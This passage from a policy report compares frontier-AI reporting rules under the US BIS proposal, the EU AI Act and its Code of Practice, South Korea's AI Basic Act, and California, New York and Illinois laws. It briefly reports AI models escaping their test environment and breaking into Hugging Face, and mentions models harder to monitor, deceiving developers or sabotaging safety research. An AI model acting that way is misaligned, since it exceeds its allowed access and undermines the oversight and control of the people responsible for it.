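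BIS justified its interest in test results by pointing to military supply. It wrote in the preamble that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI models, and that an unreliable model could cause accidents that injured people. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how developers had tested their models before it could decide which ones the defence industry could use. The government also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare for enemies who exploited them. These are reasons to gather information for purchasing and planning, but the press release read more like a case for regulation. In it, BIS called the information vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the rule contained no such standards.

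In the preamble, BIS repeated the four hazards listed in the order, from biological weapons to self-replication. In the operative text, it asked only for performance in "relevant AI red-team testing" and mentioned neither the hazards nor NIST's testing guidance. A company could therefore have argued that its self-replication tests were not "relevant". BIS could also have asked about bias, because it had kept the order's broad definition of red-teaming.

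*Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, offered a redraft that restored the missing list of hazards and added a reference to NIST's draft guidance. BIS had also copied the order's description of mitigations as steps "to improve performance on these red-team tests". In a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested "improve safety" instead.

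METR wanted developers to report the results of relevant evaluations they had already done, but neither its redraft nor BIS's text required a company to run any tests.

### The estimate of 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that the rule would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. With 15 companies, the total comes to about 333 hours each per year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one employee.

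Three trade groups called this estimate too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had surveyed its members, gave the fullest explanation. It said a company would have to bring together the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, carry out its evaluations and red-team tests, and forecast its customers' compute needs, with lawyers supporting all of them. SIIA also cited its members' experience of how complex the data would be. According to CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, and BIS would have trouble reviewing so much information every quarter.

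The trade groups are probably right that BIS underestimated the hours. Two weeks of one person's time is very little for a document that describes a training programme, its security and its test results, and that lawyers must check before it goes to the government. But none of the groups offered its own figure, so it is hard to say how far off BIS was. The Chamber also slightly misread the estimate when it called 333 hours BIS's maximum. That is the lowest average BIS's numbers allow, because with only five companies the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

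The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) agreed with BIS that compliance would cost little compared with developing the models. The advocacy group's claim is plausible. Even if BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten and each hour costs $200, a company would spend about $670,000 a year, less than 1% of the roughly $100 million that a single training run of 10^26 operations costs at the chip price Heim assumed. A stronger objection is that the work would take up the time of evaluators and security engineers, who are scarce. SIIA's worry about start-ups is less convincing because few companies could afford to reach the threshold.

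### What commenters wanted changed

None of the three trade groups asked BIS to drop red-team results from the reports. They accepted that developers would report on safety, but tried to limit how often they reported, how much and to whom. Several research and advocacy groups wanted BIS to collect more and to hear about surprises sooner. These included the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on large-scale technological risks and made its proposals in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024); Palisade Research, which published a summary of its comment; and the think tank IAPS, which listed its proposals in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

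| Commenter | When companies should report | What BIS should change or collect |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | Clearer instructions; reports exempt from public records requests |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Only data critical to national security; more room for explanatory answers |
| CCIA | Once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions | Only essential data; a questionnaire written through open consultation |
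| Future of Life Institute | Quarterly, and within a week of discovering unforeseen behaviour | Raw red-team data, anomalous results and anonymized profiles of the testers |
| METR | No change proposed | Results on the four hazards; scores on specific benchmarks |
| MIRI | Quarterly, with prompt notice of unplanned developments | Forecasts of capabilities, shutdown procedures and details of clusters |
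| Palisade Research | Quarterly, and within five days of a major capability gain with imminent defence implications | Interviews with staff, forecasts, and a summary for non-experts |
| IAPS | Quarterly, with extra reports after rapid breakthroughs | Voluntary reports from staff and third parties |

The disagreement over timing comes from different ideas of what the reports were for. Annual reports are enough to show the industry's strength but not to give warning, since a company could plan, train and release a model between reports. BIS had said the reports would serve both purposes. As a compromise, CCIA suggested that if nothing had changed about the models and clusters a company had already reported, the company could simply confirm that they were still in operation.

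FLI made the most demanding proposals about test results. It wanted companies to report the raw inputs and outputs of red-team exercises because they usually report averages, which can hide the worst cases. In its example, 100 biologists test whether a model helps with making a biological weapon. The model improves their ability by 10% on average, but ten of them improve by 20% and another ten don't improve at all. If a company couldn't share the raw data, FLI wanted at least the range and distribution of the results.

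FLI wanted information about the testers for a similar reason. A reassuring result means little if the people testing for biological dangers knew little biology or stood to gain from the model's release. BIS would therefore have received each tester's field, years of experience, type of employer and possible conflicts of interest, but not their name. This information seems useful and easy to provide. It is harder to judge whether BIS should have received the raw data, because it could include the model's most dangerous answers, which BIS would have had to keep secure.

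METR wanted results that officials could compare. For biology, it suggested scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, along with "uplift studies", which measure how much better people plan a biological weapon with a model's help than without it. For cyberattacks, it suggested Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It also proposed a checklist based on the five security levels for model weights in a report by the research organization RAND, and a survey asking a company's staff how much faster they expected AI to progress in the next year.

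SIIA had warned that benchmarks go out of date, and METR agreed that other benchmarks would replace or supplement the ones it listed. They differed on how specific the questions should be. BIS could have asked for both a fixed set of tests, which makes results comparable between companies, and the open-ended answers SIIA preferred, which let a company explain, for instance, that it had put a safeguard in the finished product rather than in the model.

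FLI, Palisade and IAPS each proposed a channel for employees to report directly to BIS, so that it would not hear only from a company's official representatives. Palisade also wanted BIS to choose staff from several teams and interview them every quarter, and wanted companies to confirm that their non-disclosure agreements would not stop anyone from using the channel. BIS's proposed rule had no comparable way of checking a report. BIS could send back an incomplete answer, but a complete and misleading one would have been hard to detect.

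The "other information" topic could have been interpreted broadly. MIRI proposed using it to ask who in a company could shut down or contain a dangerous model, what criteria they would use, and whether the company had practised doing it. The order mentioned none of this. MIRI wrote that the questions might encourage companies without such procedures to develop them.

The two camps were closer on confidentiality. BIS had promised to protect the reports under the DPA, which forbids publishing such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The trade groups wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. SIIA also objected to sending sensitive material by email, particularly to emailing an encrypted file and then its password. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, and the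 Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform.

The groups differed more over what should happen to the information afterwards. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only records narrowly tailored to national defence. MIRI proposed tiers of secrecy. Algorithmic secrets and the location of model weights would be in the highest tier, and evaluation results would be in a middle tier that the government's AI Safety Institute could see. IAPS went further and suggested that BIS might sort the reports and pass critical safety and security information to other bodies.

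The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that compute is a poor measure of risk and that performance thresholds should trigger reporting instead. The think tank wanted BIS to follow NIST's draft guidelines, which assess models by their capabilities. Performance thresholds might have identified dangerous models more accurately, but only after training, so BIS would have lost its six months' notice.

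The same think tank pointed out that questions about who owns and possesses the weights do not suit open-source projects, to which many people in different countries may contribute informally. Few informal groups could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but the question about possession still does not suit a large company that publishes its weights, because anyone may then hold a copy and little is left to protect from theft.

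### What became of the rule

Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order three months later. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but BIS had also cited the DPA as its authority, so in principle it could have continued without the order.

The Commerce Department had not finished the rule by spring 2025, when its regulatory agenda still listed it at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The same agenda listed another Biden rule, on the export of advanced AI chips, under a title beginning with "Rescinding", whereas the reporting rule kept its original name. An agenda entry is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule, because agencies often carry old items forward.

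BIS had classed the rule as a significant regulatory action, so a final version would have needed review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) listed four BIS rules awaiting review on July 19, 2026, but not the reporting rule. The rule appears to be dormant but not formally withdrawn. The quarterly reports never began, so the "pilot" survey of January 2024 was the main time the federal government used the order to compel developers to report their safety test results.

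## The European Union and South Korea: linking a threshold to safety evidence

Unlike the American order, the EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models and make them safer, but the notice triggered by its compute threshold is very short. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also imposes safety duties above a threshold and requires companies to report to a ministry on how they carried them out.

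### The presumption and the notice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This is a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent.

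Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission therefore doesn't have to test the model first, and a company that disagrees has to argue against the presumption. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a measure that adjusts the details of an EU law without new legislation. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 27, 2026, still lists 10^25 as the threshold.

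Article 52 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must contain "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission's 2025 guidelines ask for two things in particular:

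- the estimated training compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures;
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations.

For the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, the provider would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the formula it used. It would not have to describe its chips, its security or the model's capabilities. The email notice that BIS proposed in the United States was about as short, but BIS would have followed it with a questionnaire.

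Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins, so the two-week notification period can end before there is a model to test. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting, because later fine-tuning adds to the total. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the provider.

The presumption could miss a small but capable model that learned from a larger one. The Commission could still classify it on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but somebody would first have to notice how capable it was.

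### Capability evidence in the notice

In its notice, a provider can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. Under Article 52, the argument must be "sufficiently substantiated" and can succeed only in exceptional cases. Because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities, the provider has to present evidence about what the model can do.

Under the guidelines, this evidence should include actual or forecast benchmark results. A provider can forecast results with a scaling analysis, in which it trains smaller models and extrapolates from their scores. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its training data and the tools it is likely to use.

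The Commission may therefore receive evaluation results with the notice, but only from companies that want to avoid the classification. A company that accepts it sends its training compute figure and the method used to calculate it, so at this stage the Commission learns most about the models that their developers consider weak.

Under the guidelines, a provider cannot keep a model out of the class by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk. A model that refuses to help with weapons still belongs in the class if its underlying capabilities are high enough. The provider can point to the refusals later, when it shows how it has reduced the risk. The American order took the same approach.

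The provider must still meet all the duties while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Providers may use this route more often as the leading models improve, because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of capability. If the leading models now take about 10^27 operations, as EconoTimes reported, a company training a model with 2 × 10^25 operations is far behind on compute and has a reasonable case. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models were already concerned that the threshold was becoming outdated, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Raising the threshold would save the Commission from reading detailed evidence about the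 models that probably concern it least.

### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 imposes separate duties on providers of models with systemic risk. As set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which overlaps with red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
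- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The incident requirement is the only one that obliges the provider to tell the AI Office anything without being asked. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes test results and to hand it over on request, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

Under the Act alone, a provider that receives no requests might send the AI Office only one compute figure and, after a serious incident, a report. The commitment to send test results regularly comes from a voluntary code.

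### The Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with Article 55. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof.

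A signatory prepares two main documents. In the Framework, it describes how it assesses risks in general and which risks it would accept. In the Safety and Security Model Report, it applies the Framework to a particular model. The dates below are for a signatory's first model above the threshold, if the company plans the training run on March 1, 2027 and takes all the time allowed.

| Date | What the company must do |
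|---|---|
| March 15, 2027 | Notify the Commission under Article 52 |
| April 12 | Finish and approve the Framework |
| April 19 | Give the AI Office access to the Framework |
| October 1 | Release the model in the EU and provide the Model Report |
| October 22 | Provide the Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay |
| April 1, 2028 | Update the report, if the model has changed and is still among the company's most capable |

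A company may delay its report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report that justifies the release and describes technical developments that affect the wider risks, but this need not contain the evaluation results. Officials could therefore receive the results three weeks after the public started using the model. Even when the report arrives on time, the code sets no waiting period for officials to read it.

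The full report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The company explains how it ran and scored each test, how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities and, where that makes sense, how the scores compare with human performance. It also describes the time, access and other resources it gave its testers, and attaches any available reports by independent evaluators.

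For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five random samples of test inputs and model outputs. This is much less than the raw data the Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to collect. Five samples will miss many rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including one (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must include any individual result that materially affects its view of a risk.

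The report also has to justify the release, which the American order did not require. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how much margin for error it has allowed, and what would make its reasoning fail. It must also describe its safety mitigations and their limits, the attackers its security is meant to stop, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Samwald and colleagues also ask for news that could affect other developers' models, such as techniques that make it easier to spread training across several sites.

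A signatory must act on bad results as well as report them. It has promised to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must add mitigations and assess the risks again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model. But the company chooses its own criteria, so it largely decides what counts as safe enough until the AI Office challenges it. For most risks, it sets measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains why they are suitable.

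The AI Office receives the full report, except for passages that national security law requires the company to redact. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

A company that has not signed the code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. They also say that it may receive more requests for information. It does not have to deliver a Model Report by a set date, but it must still test its model, reduce the risks and have evidence that it has done so.

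The code expands what companies report, because officials automatically receive in a report what they would otherwise have to request as documents. But it is a weak example of "mission creep", because EU legislators had already imposed the testing and safety duties and provided for codes of practice in the same Act. The Model Report gives the AI Office a way to check compliance with those duties.

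### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct problems and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU regime therefore covers all five steps on the scale from compute facts to the power to block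 a model, although the notice triggered by compute covers only the first.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act in July 2026. It postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The main duties for general-purpose models generally stayed the same, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

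The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials had been very cooperative until then. He says the requests show that officials now expect companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

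It is unclear how many notices and Model Reports the AI Office has received. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, and a complete list would at least show how many models it has classified. The drafters of the code's safety chapter had about five to 15 providers in mind. More than 30 companies received the August requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. That figure is a poor guide to the number of reports, because the requests also went to companies whose models are below the threshold for systemic risk.

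Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers began. With 15 providers to supervise, that is two or three people for each, which may be enough to read Model Reports carefully but not to repeat many of the tests. In November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

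An incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 recounts that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Under the code, a signatory should report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role.

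Huxiu argues that the Act may not have covered the models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and its duties fall on companies that place models on the market. The Commission can answer this for models that a company intends to release, because its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main pre-training run. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model that a company keeps for itself. Such a model could be more capable than anything on sale and still not trigger a notice or a Model Report.

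By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. A compute notice would have contained none of this information, and a Model Report written before an incident can only include predictions of it.

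### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act and its Enforcement Decree, which supplies the details, took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the US government's market guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety obligations for frontier AI a world first. That claim is hard to accept because the EU's Article 55 had applied since August 2025, although nobody could yet enforce it.

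The Act covers AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's draft notice on safety generally set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. In December 2025, the ministry said it would finalize the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

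The Korean threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would trigger a notice in the EU but not in South Korea. Crossing the EU threshold puts a model in the regulated class unless its provider successfully argues that it doesn't belong there. Under the Korean draft, the government considers compute together with the other criteria, so crossing the threshold does not by itself determine whether a model is regulated.

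Under Article 32 of the Korean Act, the company responsible for a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the ministry.

"Results" here means the outcome of the company's risk management, which is broader than test scores but possibly less informative. If a company assessed a risk by testing the model, its scores would naturally belong in the submission. But a company could also describe its procedures at length and say little about what the model can do. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail on the scope of its obligations, so that scope depends largely on the decree and the ministry's guidelines.

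Companies already have to meet these duties, but in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year on fines. The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. If it keeps its promise, no company will pay a fine before January 22, 2027. The Act also caps fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for any company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

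Critics disagree about whether South Korea's law requires too much or too little. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours lighter technology regulation, objects to blunt compute thresholds and to "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the draft decree made the law's regulatory functions largely symbolic by delaying consequences and narrowing the law's reach.

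Both criticisms can be right. A company may have to produce a lot of paperwork from which officials learn little about danger, and face almost no penalty for doing it badly. ITIF's complaint about process is more useful for designing a report, because it is a reason to ask for more evidence about how the system performs. Limiting the submission to facts about compute would not resolve that complaint.

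### Two ways to connect a report to a safety duty

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | Generally 10^26 operations, with further risk criteria |
| Report triggered by the threshold | Compute estimate and method, within two weeks | Results of the company's risk management |
| Safety duties | Mitigate systemic risks and secure the model | Mitigate risks and respond to incidents |
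| How officials get test results | In the Model Report from signatories, or on request | In the submission, if the company's risk assessment used tests |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won, after a grace period |

The EU can keep its notice short because Article 55 separately requires the company to produce safety evidence. The notice only has to identify the company for the AI Office, often before the model exists. The Commission could therefore cut the notice to a single line without removing any safety duty, or rewrite the Model Report without losing the early warning it gets from the notice.

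Companies submit South Korea's report after doing at least some of the safety work, so it is less useful as a warning that a large training run is about to start, but better suited to checking compliance. A company could have satisfied the American order with an empty section on test results, but one that sent the Korean ministry a report with no risk assessment would be admitting that it had broken the law.

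## California, New York and Illinois: laws that ask for risk assessments

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to publish or file summaries of their risk assessments. California was the first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois borrowed much of its text for laws that start to apply in January 2027. All three states rely on safety policies that the companies write themselves.

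### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

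Most of the duties concerning risk apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with few sales could spend $100 million on a training run of 10^26 operations and still not be a large developer. It would have to report serious incidents and publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. The act's penalty clause also names only large developers, so it is unclear what California could do under the act if the start-up published nothing.

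In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cited outside estimates that only a few models had passed the threshold, and expected models from other major laboratories to pass it soon. It noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions.

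### What large developers publish and file

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

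The framework has to explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it checks for them and what it does when it finds them. It must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. SB 53 does not set a danger level or name a test, so its testing and safety duties are largely the ones companies write into their own frameworks. For example, if a company writes that it will test whether every model can help with biological weapons before release, it then has a legal duty to do so.

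A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card, the document that companies already publish with major models, can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years.

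The act does not specify how detailed a summary must be. A company could probably comply with a few paragraphs, far less than the EU requires in a Model Report.

Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what such reports should contain. They suggest covering the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, its safety mitigations and its governance.

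The word "any" again raises Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that a duty to report results can discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if no rule specifies how thorough the assessments must be, a company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. SB 53 limits the problem a little, because a company must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use and then follow that description. But the company still decides how often and how carefully to assess those risks.

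Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Penalties for large developers can reach $1 million per violation, about 1% of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at the price Heim assumed. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them.

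### Results without a compute notice

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that it has crossed 10^26 operations. Suppose a large developer starts a training run above the threshold in March, begins using the model internally in June and releases it in December. The company needs a framework on its website in March, but it probably already has one from an earlier model. OES might first learn about the new model from a summary of risks from internal use, sent after June. If the company does not assess those risks, officials might not learn about the model until its release in December.

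Even in December, the company does not have to state the model's training compute. Companies also publish system cards for smaller models, so having a card does not mean a model is above the threshold.

On the five-step scale from compute facts to the power to block a model, SB 53 covers the middle three steps (security measures, evaluation results and mitigations) but not compute facts or the power to block. Each company decides for itself whether it meets the compute threshold, so one that undercounts, by mistake or on purpose, files nothing. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, because it told the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. Requiring a two-line notice to OES at the start of training would have partly fixed the problem with little effort, and would have given the state months of warning that it does not get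 now.

### What SB 1047 would have added

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits, maintain a kill switch and determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told the site that the bill would have required companies to take further measures to avoid losing control of their models.

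In his veto message, Newsom objected to focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). A year later he still signed a bill that selected models by size, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. This bill differed from the vetoed one mainly in what companies above the threshold had to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the change as part of a wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

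SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut down their models. An earlier version of SB 53 treated shutdown as "a disclosure requirement only", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act does not mention shutdown.

The final act also dropped a requirement for annual outside audits, which the earlier version had postponed until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. Companies now only have to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

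By September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) were calling SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in their analysis of the final text. California's legislation therefore began with safety duties and ended mostly with disclosure, the opposite of "mission creep". The main exception is a developer's duty to comply with its own framework.

### New York and Illinois

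Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to match California's law more closely. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the act uses the same compute threshold.

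New York added a requirement much closer to a compute notice. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and its owners if it is privately or closely held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Officials learn who may be training a large model, but not when, where or with how much compute. A company already on file could start a new training run without reporting it in its next statement.

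The act also set up an office within DFS to oversee these companies, which pay for it. When DFS writes regulations under the act, it can consider making companies report or publish more information for the sake of safety and openness, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Like the "other information" topic in BIS's proposed rule, this could let officials ask for much more than the legislature listed. But the report that DFS could expand already includes safety results, and the legislature granted the power openly. Lawmakers had earlier narrowed the bill by removing a requirement for outside audits.

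Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework requirement is also among the provisions that take effect later. The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Greenberg Traurig.

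| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Registration | None | Statement of identity and ownership, renewed every two years, with fees | Required, with fees |
| Test results | Summaries in a public report at release; summaries of internal risks to OES | Same public report as California | Public disclosures modelled largely on California's |
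| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A compliance audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. It does not retest the model or establish whether those tests were the right ones, so an auditor may have to report full compliance even when the company's framework is weak.

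### The first year in California

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation of a violation. It said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at this level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

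OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

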